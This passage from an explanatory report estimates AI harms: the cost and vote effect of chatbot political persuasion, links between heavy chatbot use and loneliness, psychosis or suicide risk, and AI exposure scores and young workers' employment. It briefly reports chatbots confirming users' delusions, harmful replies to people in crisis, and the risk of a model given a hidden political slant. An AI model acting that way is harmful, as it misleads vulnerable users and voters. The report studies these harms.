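*$3.68 per conversation ÷ 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation = $74 per persuaded voter*

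Offering people $1 to take part reduced the figure to $53. Recruiting them through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants, reduced it to $48.

Chatbots look cheaper than the ad here only because the team cut the ad's effect by 99 percent and did not cut the chatbot's. The table shows how other discounts would change the comparison.

| Method | Cost per contact | Share of survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
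|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 1 percent (lowest expert) | $100 |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 14 percent (median expert) | $7 |
| Chatbot, recruited on Meta | $3.68 | 100 percent | $74 |
| Chatbot, recruited on Meta for $1 | $2.64 | 100 percent | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 100 percent | $48 |
| Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 14 percent | $341 |

The ad becomes the cheapest option once it keeps more than about 2 percent of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues used a figure of 1 percent because field experiments often find that campaigns change very few minds, and experts tend to overrate persuasion. That figure is also a cautious default for anyone worried about chatbots, since it makes the ad look weak. It is doubtful as a best estimate, because it was the lowest of 12 answers. The chatbot's survey effect probably needs a smaller discount than the ad's,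 since a person who types replies is paying attention. It still needs some discount, because the people recruited on Meta engaged less than those recruited on Prolific.

The number of people willing to talk to a chatbot limits its use for persuasion more than the price does. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (0.9 percent) wrote two or more messages. The team estimates that if half of all American adults saw the ad, about 1.1 million would hold such a conversation and 57,000 would be lasting converts. At the prices in the test, that would cost about $4 million. A national campaign could easily afford this, but it would then have only the other half of adults left to recruit from.

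Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models in August 2025 on the same question about college fees. The models raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $32 and $49, but the study measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. It also found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts and evidence. In a second test that November, the instruction helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

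### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who now supports a policy. That person may already have favoured the candidate who supports it, or may care more about something else. An estimate of changed votes needs another factor:

*changed votes = voters × share who hold a conversation × effect per conversation × share of the effect left on polling day × share of changed opinions that become changed votes*

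Suppose 1 percent of the 10 million voters in an election talk to a chatbot that argues for one candidate's policies. That gives 100,000 conversations. If each has a 10 percent chance of changing an opinion, 10,000 people change their minds, and if 40 percent of the effect lasts, 4,000 still hold the new opinion on polling day. If one in ten of them votes differently, the chatbot has changed 400 votes. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other shifts the margin by two, so the margin moves by 800 votes, or 0.008 percent of the total.

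The next table moves one factor at a time and keeps the others at these values.

| Factor | Starting value | Range | Changed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who hold a conversation | 1 percent | 0.04–30 percent | 16–12,000 |
| Effect per conversation | 10 points | 2.5–20 points | 100–800 |
| Share of the effect left | 40 percent | 15–100 percent | 150–1,000 |
| Changed opinions that become votes | 10 percent | 1–50 percent | 40–2,000 |

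The range for the effect runs from the lowest shift in Argyle and colleagues to the average for the models of August 2025, and crudely treats scale points and people as interchangeable. The high end for persistence assumes a conversation on the eve of the election. The low end assumes one two months earlier, and that the second month takes away as large a share of the effect as the first. The lowest exposure is Prolific's 110,000 American users as a share of all American adults. The highest is a guess at exposure if people's everyday chatbots argued politics with them. The range for the last factor is also a guess. The resulting estimate runs from less than one vote changed, with every factor at its lowest, to 300,000, or 3 percent of the electorate, with every factor at its highest.

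Some evidence on the last factor suggests that a fixed ratio between opinions and actions may be the wrong model. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, and gained signatures mainly among people who already agreed.

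A chatbot could therefore affect an election by getting supporters to vote, without changing anyone's opinion, and the formula above would not count this effect. But voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and these participants, too, were in a paid survey.

Even an exact count of changed votes wouldn't measure harm, because persuasion is a legitimate part of democratic debate, as Chen and colleagues (2026) write. They see the risk in foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation. These experiments allow a count of false claims, but none yields an effect factor for a vote that someone changed because of one.

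### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterm elections provide real campaign data on AI-generated ads, though not on chatbot conversations. Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting such ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* (UA.News) puts the number of ads at nearly 300. Over 90 percent of the money supported Republicans.

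The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Its staff find AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They will miss realistic ads with no label, so the count is too low. By early September they had found just under $80 million of spending on AI ads. Spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion a month earlier, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the known AI ads made up less than 3 percent of the total.

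Dividing $187 million by $100 per persuaded voter gives 1.9 million people. Applying the median expert's discount raises that to 26 million. Neither number measures the effect of AI, because without it the same groups would probably have spent much of the money on filmed ads. The added effect is the difference in effect between the AI ad and the ad it replaced, plus the effect of any airtime bought with the savings. Those savings can be large. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that, according to one ad maker, a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

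The evidence on votes is much weaker than the evidence on spending. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) relies on the judgement of campaign strategists, one of whom thought many of the ads too absurd to work, and on the losses of many of the candidates, who might have lost by more without the ads. Two results in Texas don't show what effect the ads had either. An AI-generated ad showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Cornyn lost the Republican primary to Ken Paxton. Paxton's side then made several deepfakes of the Democrat James Talarico, who won in November.

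Polls don't measure how much AI ads change votes either. Rafferty (2026) reports in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* that 43 percent of voters in one poll said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. But people who were completely fooled wouldn't know to say so, and some who said they were fooled may have voted as they always do. Researchers could at least measure the difference in persuasiveness between an AI ad and a filmed version of the same ad by showing each to a random group of voters.

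Only 27 percent of the AI ads found by mid-October carried a disclaimer. But labels may not reduce the persuasive effect much. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

The 2024 election shows the risk of predicting harm from capability alone. Experts expected a flood of deepfakes before the vote, but it never came, according to *Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024). False claims did spread widely, but mostly through ordinary text posts and images taken out of context. People who wanted to mislead voters had the tools to make deepfakes but didn't need them.

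### Whether attention limits the harm

Many people think chatbots will have a limited effect on elections because voters have little time for politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes attention as a critical bottleneck, since the long, fact-heavy conversations that work best are also the hardest to get people to have. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the point about digital content in general. The most widely seen posts often reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical ones, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In the worked example, likewise, the range is eightfold for the effect and 750-fold for exposure.

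Personal chatbots weaken this argument because nobody has to buy voters' attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Campaigns also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. If 30 percent of voters, instead of 1 percent, had a political conversation with a chatbot that took a side, the 400 changed votes in the example would become 12,000.

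But such conversations may be a much weaker dose. A voter who asks how two tax plans differ isn't getting nine minutes of argument from a model instructed to persuade. A chatbot without such instructions may also push some users left and others right, and those shifts would partly cancel out in the vote count. The danger is greatest if a developer, or someone who has gained control of the model, gives it a consistent slant. Knowing about the slant would only partly protect users. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 people in which a warning that the model was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28 percent.

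Regular users would also get many doses. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media fade quickly and add up over repeated exposures. The chatbot experiments measure the effect of one conversation, and multiplying it by a hundred would assume that every conversation adds the same amount, which they didn't test. The tenth conversation might add almost nothing, or it might work better than the first because the user has come to trust the chatbot.

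The 30 percent exposure figure in the table is currently a guess. Developers are in the best position to measure exposure because the conversations run on their servers. They could count how many users discuss an election in the month before it and how often the model argues for one side.

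## Heavy chatbot use and mental health

Most persuasion experiments measure the effect of one conversation. The mental health concern is that hundreds of conversations over months might leave a user lonelier, dependent on the chatbot or convinced of things that aren't true. Asking whether more time with a chatbot makes people worse off is much like asking whether a higher dose of a chemical does more harm. Researchers can test this experimentally for mild outcomes such as loneliness, and several teams have. For psychosis and suicide, they have to rely mostly on counts of conversations and on medical records.

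### The MIT–OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from MIT and ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three topic types (personal, non-personal or free choice), for nine conditions in all. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

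The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, reported that people who used either of the chatbot's two voices ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed.

The more worrying result concerned time spent with the chatbot, which the team didn't assign. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who talked longer were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the team adjusted for their earlier scores. The associations were small but unlikely to be due to chance.

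Average loneliness fell slightly during the month. Every participant used the chatbot, so the fall could be due to the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues point out. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

### When users choose their own dose

The link with daily minutes isn't a dose-response relation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes only part of the problem. A participant whose partner leaves in the second week might be no lonelier than average on day 1, but by day 28 be very lonely and have talked to the chatbot every evening. In the regression, this person would count as evidence that longer use increases loneliness, even if the chatbot made those evenings easier.

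Alongside the trial, OpenAI and MIT released a second study based on almost 40 million ChatGPT interactions and a survey of 4,076 users. According to Gizmodo's *Lonely people are even sadder after using chatbots, research finds*, people who reported feeling more alone after heavy use tended to have felt alone before they started.

The trial does contain a fairer test of whether more time with a chatbot causes harm, though a weak one. People randomly assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people assigned to text used it for 4.4. Because the assignment was random, loneliness can't explain the extra time. If time spent did much harm, the expressive-voice group should have ended up worse off, but the revised paper found no significant difference. However, the groups differed by only about two minutes a day, and a voice may affect people in ways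 unrelated to time.

### Trials that assign the dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to a toxicologist's experiment. The dose was the strength of the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings or confiding in the user. They trained a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens this behaviour, and applied it at set levels from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

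Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where people also liked the chatbot less. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the same scale, so making typical chatbots somewhat warmer would move them towards the peak. Participants who used the warm versions rated their sadness at ending conversations 6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who used the cold versions.

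Their mental health was no different, however. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the gap between users of the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people assigned to discuss politics. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, though the team didn't decide at random who had one conversation and who had a month of them.

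Kirk and colleagues also calculated a "number needed to harm", the epidemiological term for how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed. For every 23 people who got a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, one more came to want it more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the number fell to 11. The "harm" here is a pattern in participants' ratings, so the number only resembles an effect factor. The team regards the pattern as a sign of dependency, and it may prove to be one over a longer period, but warmth had no measurable effect on participants' health over the four weeks.

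Whether a chatbot appears to help also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The reductions were momentary, though they recurred throughout a week of use. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students, in which only those who texted a randomly chosen peer became less lonely. A supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. These results are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly without changing how lonely someone is from week to week. Similarly, Kirk's team found that the warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but by less as the month went on.

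Researchers can also encourage some participants to use a chatbot but leave the choice to them. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a trial in which they encourage a random group to have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days, while the other group carries on as usual.

Statisticians call this a randomised encouragement design. Some people ignore the nudge and some in the other group use a chatbot anyway, so the plain difference between the groups understates the effect of use. Analysts can correct for this:

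*effect of daily use = difference in loneliness between groups ÷ difference in the share who talk daily*

Suppose the nudge raises the share who talk daily from 10 to 50 percent, and the nudged group ends up 0.02 points lonelier. The effect of daily use is then 0.02 ÷ 0.4, or 0.05 points. This assumes that the nudge affects loneliness only through chatbot use, which is doubtful if a daily reminder to discuss personal matters makes people dwell on them.

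The result also applies only to people who start talking daily because of the nudge. Someone who already talks to a chatbot every night would do so in either group and so contributes nothing to the estimate. Before the trial, 4 percent of Kirk's British participants already used AI daily for companionship or emotional support. Most public concern is about people like them, but an encouragement trial doesn't measure the effect on them.

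### A year of use

Surveys that follow people for longer do include heavy users, but participants still choose their own dose. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question, people whose social use of chatbots increased went on to become lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. Both directions may be real, but the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots comes from the better measure.

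In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the first survey did not by itself predict lower well-being at the second. People who were still heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person.

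The team interprets this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured the well-being it is supposed to explain. Someone who fell out with their friends, became unhappy and turned to Character.AI would produce the same data. The links were also weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use was associated, through less time with people, with a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being.

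Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such a correction can use only what they knew about people at the start, so it can't show what happened afterwards to the 743 who didn't return.

### Counting people in distress

None of these studies is large enough to provide evidence about psychosis or suicide. The main evidence on the scale of those problems comes from developers' own logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users whose conversations show signs of serious trouble in a given week. It doesn't give the number of users, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites over 800 million a week. Multiplying the share by the number of users gives the third column.

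| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1,200,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. We also can't tell from the weekly figures how many people are affected in a year, because the same 560,000 people might show signs of psychosis or mania every week, or they might be mostly new people each time.

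Many of the flagged users may be healthy. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the company's method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged users.

Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users who are planning suicide or losing touch with reality would not measure how much harm ChatGPT adds. People experienced these crises before chatbots existed, and with hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT will receive messages from many people going through them. To estimate added harm, analysts need the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI's method can't supply that rate because it classifies ChatGPT conversations, which non-users don't have. The comparison needs a measure available for both groups, such as survey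 responses or hospital records.

Analysts also need to know what the replies changed. A bad reply may push someone towards an attempt, and a good one may persuade them to call a friend. For suicide, the sum would be:

*added attempts = people who get a harmful reply × added risk − people who get a helpful reply × risk removed*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of the 1.2 million people get a harmful reply, and that each one raises the chance of an attempt by 1 in 10,000. That adds 6 attempts a week. If each of the other 1.14 million replies lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000, together they prevent about 11 attempts a week, more than the harmful replies cause. If each lowers it by only 1 in a million, they prevent about 1, leaving a net increase of about 5 a week. No one has measured either change in risk, so we don't know whether ChatGPT causes more attempts than it prevents.

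OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standard by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company doesn't say what share of replies in ordinary use still fell short. In test conversations on these topics chosen to be difficult, 91 percent of the new model's replies met the standard, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. This is a capability evaluation, and it relies on a standard about which clinicians often disagree. Experts OpenAI asked to judge whether replies were desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

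### Signs that a conversation changed someone

Sharma and McCain of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and two co-authors tried to learn more from the same kind of data. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300, they found severe potential for what they call reality distortion, for example because Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The 0.076 percent figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, because it is a share of conversations and OpenAI's is a share of people.

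The team then looked for evidence that this potential had been realized, counting cases in which users had acted on a false belief they had adopted, or had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. They found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, about 720 of the 1.5 million, and signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018 percent. These figures are closer to counts of harm than anything OpenAI has published. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

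Still, the counts have no baseline. A user who acts on a false belief may have held it for years and might have acted on it anyway. For privacy reasons, the team could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't check whether a user grew more deluded over a month of use. They found that signs of real harm became more common as emotional attachment to the chatbot increased. This resembles a dose-response curve, but users' level of attachment is also self-selected.

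In feedback users sent to Anthropic, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that developers shouldn't expect users to report the problem.

### Cases in psychiatric records

Researchers in Denmark searched the notes in health records, which also contain diagnoses, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, they found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms. Aarhus University's *New research* says that the study doesn't establish causation, and that mentions of harm rose over time partly because staff became more aware of the technology.

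The rate of harm could be much higher than 38 in 54,000, because the search could find only what someone had written down. It could also be lower, if some of the 38 patients would have got worse anyway. In the case reported in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

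Coincidence will produce many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. In surveys, roughly 25 to 50 percent of people report using chatbots for their mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, although some of those surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. If the share is a quarter, about a quarter of people who develop psychosis will have used a chatbot this way even if chatbots have no effect. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that the reported cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it does.

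Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users, and a court or coroner who examines one death closely may find good evidence that a chatbot contributed to it. That evidence, too, would show that such harm is possible, which is hazard identification, but not how often it happens.

Case reports are also vague about how much people used chatbots. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 studies and cases, describes exposure in some entries only as "frequent" use or "sustained" interactions, which is too imprecise for estimating a dose-response curve.

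### Studies that could measure the relation

For loneliness and dependence, the most useful missing study is a withdrawal trial. Researchers would recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day, pay a random half of them to stop or cut down for a month or two, and compare the groups. Testing several levels of reduction would give several points on a dose-response curve. Unlike an encouragement trial, this would measure the effect on heavy users. Early results might be misleading, because people who lose a companion may feel worse for a while even if they are better off later.

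Trials of ordinary size can't reliably show whether heavy chatbot use causes rare outcomes. Suppose one person in 10,000 is admitted to hospital with a first psychosis each year, and heavy chatbot use doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group for a year. In a month-long trial with 12,000 people, the expected number of admissions at the ordinary rate is 0.1.

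Epidemiologists usually study rare diseases by starting with the patients. In a case-control study, they would compare people who had just had a first psychotic episode with similar people who hadn't, and ask how much each group had used chatbots beforehand. If 100 of 500 patients and 60 of 500 people in the comparison group had been heavy users, the odds of heavy use would be 1.8 times as high among the patients (100/400 divided by 60/440). When an illness is rare, this odds ratio is close to the risk for heavy users divided by the risk for everyone else.

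This design needs only hundreds of people, but patients may misremember how much they used a chatbot. Psychosis also often develops gradually, so someone who is already becoming ill may stay up all night talking to ChatGPT before being diagnosed. Dated logs would solve the first problem. They would also help with the second, because researchers could compare when heavy use began with when signs of illness first appeared in the messages.

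Companies hold those logs, but patients can agree to share their own. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) announced a study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. The researchers hope to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. A study of patients alone could show whether heavy use tends to come before or after a relapse, but it can't show how much more often chatbot users become ill than other people.

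Developers could run a far stronger study by giving an improved model to a random group of users a few weeks before everyone else. This would be a randomized trial of the model's replies. With consent, researchers could link both groups to hospital and death records. A few weeks would produce fewer cases than the year in the example above, so the trial would need more than the 470,000 people in that example. This is possible for a company of OpenAI's size, since 470,000 people are less than 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. The obstacles are privacy, legal risk for a company that might document its own harms, and the ethics of delaying an update that its makers believe is safer.

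Any result would also soon be out of date, because chatbots change. Fang's participants talked to GPT-4o. In the two months to October 2025, OpenAI raised GPT-5's score on difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems from 27 to 92 percent. Zhang's team collected data from September 2024 to May 2026 and couldn't see whether Character.AI had changed its models or rules in that time.

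Kirk's approach partly avoids this because it defines the dose by a property of the replies rather than by product. The team scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking behavior. They could score next year's models on the same scale and use the existing curve to predict attachment, provided that people still respond to a warm chatbot in the same way.

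## Job exposure scores and employment

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues) estimated how much of each American occupation a language model could speed up. Economists can now compare these capability estimates with more than three years of employment records, a comparison that is possible for few other AI harms.

Economists call the result an exposure score, a confusing name because the score measures AI capability. A job can score high even if nobody who does it has ever used a chatbot.

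### How to score a job

O*NET, a US government database, lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Eloundou and colleagues asked human raters and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if someone would first have to build software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with tasks that O*NET labels "core" counting double.

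Here is a simplified schoolteacher with four tasks and illustrative ratings:

| Task | Weight | Could a model halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark homework | 2 (core) | Yes, a chatbot alone | 1 |
| Manage the classroom | 2 (core) | No | 0 |
| Keep records of pupils' progress | 2 (core) | Yes, with added software | 0.5 |
| Involve parents in activities | 1 | No | 0 |

*score = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 7 = 0.43*

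Exposure scores depend heavily on the half mark given to tasks that need added software. Based on human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 if these tasks count for nothing, 0.30 if they count for half and 0.46 if they count in full.

The ratings are also rough. The raters knew language models well but mostly hadn't done the jobs they rated, and they agreed with GPT-4 only about two-thirds of the time. Even perfect ratings wouldn't distinguish jobs where a model would help workers from jobs where it would replace them, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. If a language model halves the time teachers spend marking homework, a school might employ fewer teachers, or pupils might get more feedback.

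Later scores use data on what people do with chatbots. In March 2026, Anthropic published one that counts a task only if enough people use Claude for it at work. The task gets full weight if users hand it over to the model and half weight if they work on it with the model. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. This measure is closer to exposure in the toxicologist's sense, though it leaves out use of other companies' models.

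### Young workers in high-scoring jobs

Economists sort occupations by AI exposure score and compare employment across them. Epidemiologists often take a similar approach when they can't measure each worker's dose, sorting people by occupation and comparing illness rates.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised since. It uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, all employed by clients of the payroll company ADP, and sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou's score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two highest-scoring fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three.

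*0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81*

Employment of young people in the high-scoring jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. Earlier versions of the study gave 13 and then 16 percent. Part of that increase arose because the team stopped adjusting for shocks to individual firms. With the new method, the shortfall at the time of the first version was 15 percent rather than 13.

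Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the highest-scoring fifth.

The team also estimated how employment of young workers changed in each fifth compared with the lowest-scoring fifth. The table gives the differences in percentage points and uses a slightly different sample, of firms with records back to 2018.

| Fifth of occupations | No adjustment | Adjusted for share of graduates |
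|---|---|---|
| Second lowest | +3.9 | +6.5 |
| Middle | −1.3 | +4.9 |
| Second highest | −14.5 | −6.5 |
| Highest | −17.9 | −9.1 |

If employment fell in proportion to the score, the numbers would drop steadily down each column. In the first column, they change little up to the middle fifth and then drop suddenly, which looks more like a threshold. But the margins of error are about 8 points either way, and wider in the second column, so the data don't establish the shape of the curve.

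The scores also didn't indicate that the effect would depend on age, since a 24-year-old accountant and a 50-year-old accountant have the same score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models more easily replace knowledge people can learn from books than knowledge they pick up on the job. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it.

Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in high-scoring jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose those jobs. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau study based on government records, similarly found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent in ten quarters, mainly because of reduced hiring.

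The gap may be much smaller nationally than among ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, with a range that includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

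Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, in an analysis that could have detected a rise of about one percentage point. It also found that young people were 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Both changes affected many of the jobs that have high AI exposure scores.

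*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment benefit claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk in groups with high AI exposure scores started rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. The estimated effect of exposure after the launch was no longer significant when the team let the effect of interest rates vary with the exposure score.

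Benefit claims leave out graduates who have never had a job, the group with the largest effect in the payroll data. Frank and colleagues therefore also looked at more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier classes to enter jobs with high exposure scores, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that sensitivity to interest rates and exposure to AI mostly don't go together. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has a low exposure score. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes their estimate only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. As for over-hiring, the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or computer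 occupations.

They also argue that the timing does not fit an explanation based on interest rates. High-scoring jobs boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to about their 2018–2019 position relative to other jobs. They have since fallen about 17 points further, and the decline continued after interest rates stabilised and began to fall. If low rates had caused the boom and higher rates had reversed it, the decline should have stopped near the 2018–2019 level.

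The early part of the decline is weak evidence for or against an AI effect, because several causes overlapped. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's launch, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it, and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to monetary policy. The relative decline kept growing in 2025 and 2026, which is better evidence of an AI effect because interest rates were by then a less likely cause and the models could do more.

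Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate for the highest-scoring fifth, as the table shows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge colleges teach. But graduates might be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. No occupation in the lowest-scoring fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few jobs with similar shares of graduates but different scores.

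A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, because more of them are looking for jobs while older workers can keep the ones they have. According to Higher Ed Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens consider this a large part of the explanation and link about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. In these groups, high- and low-scoring jobs differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

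### Workplaces with and without chatbots

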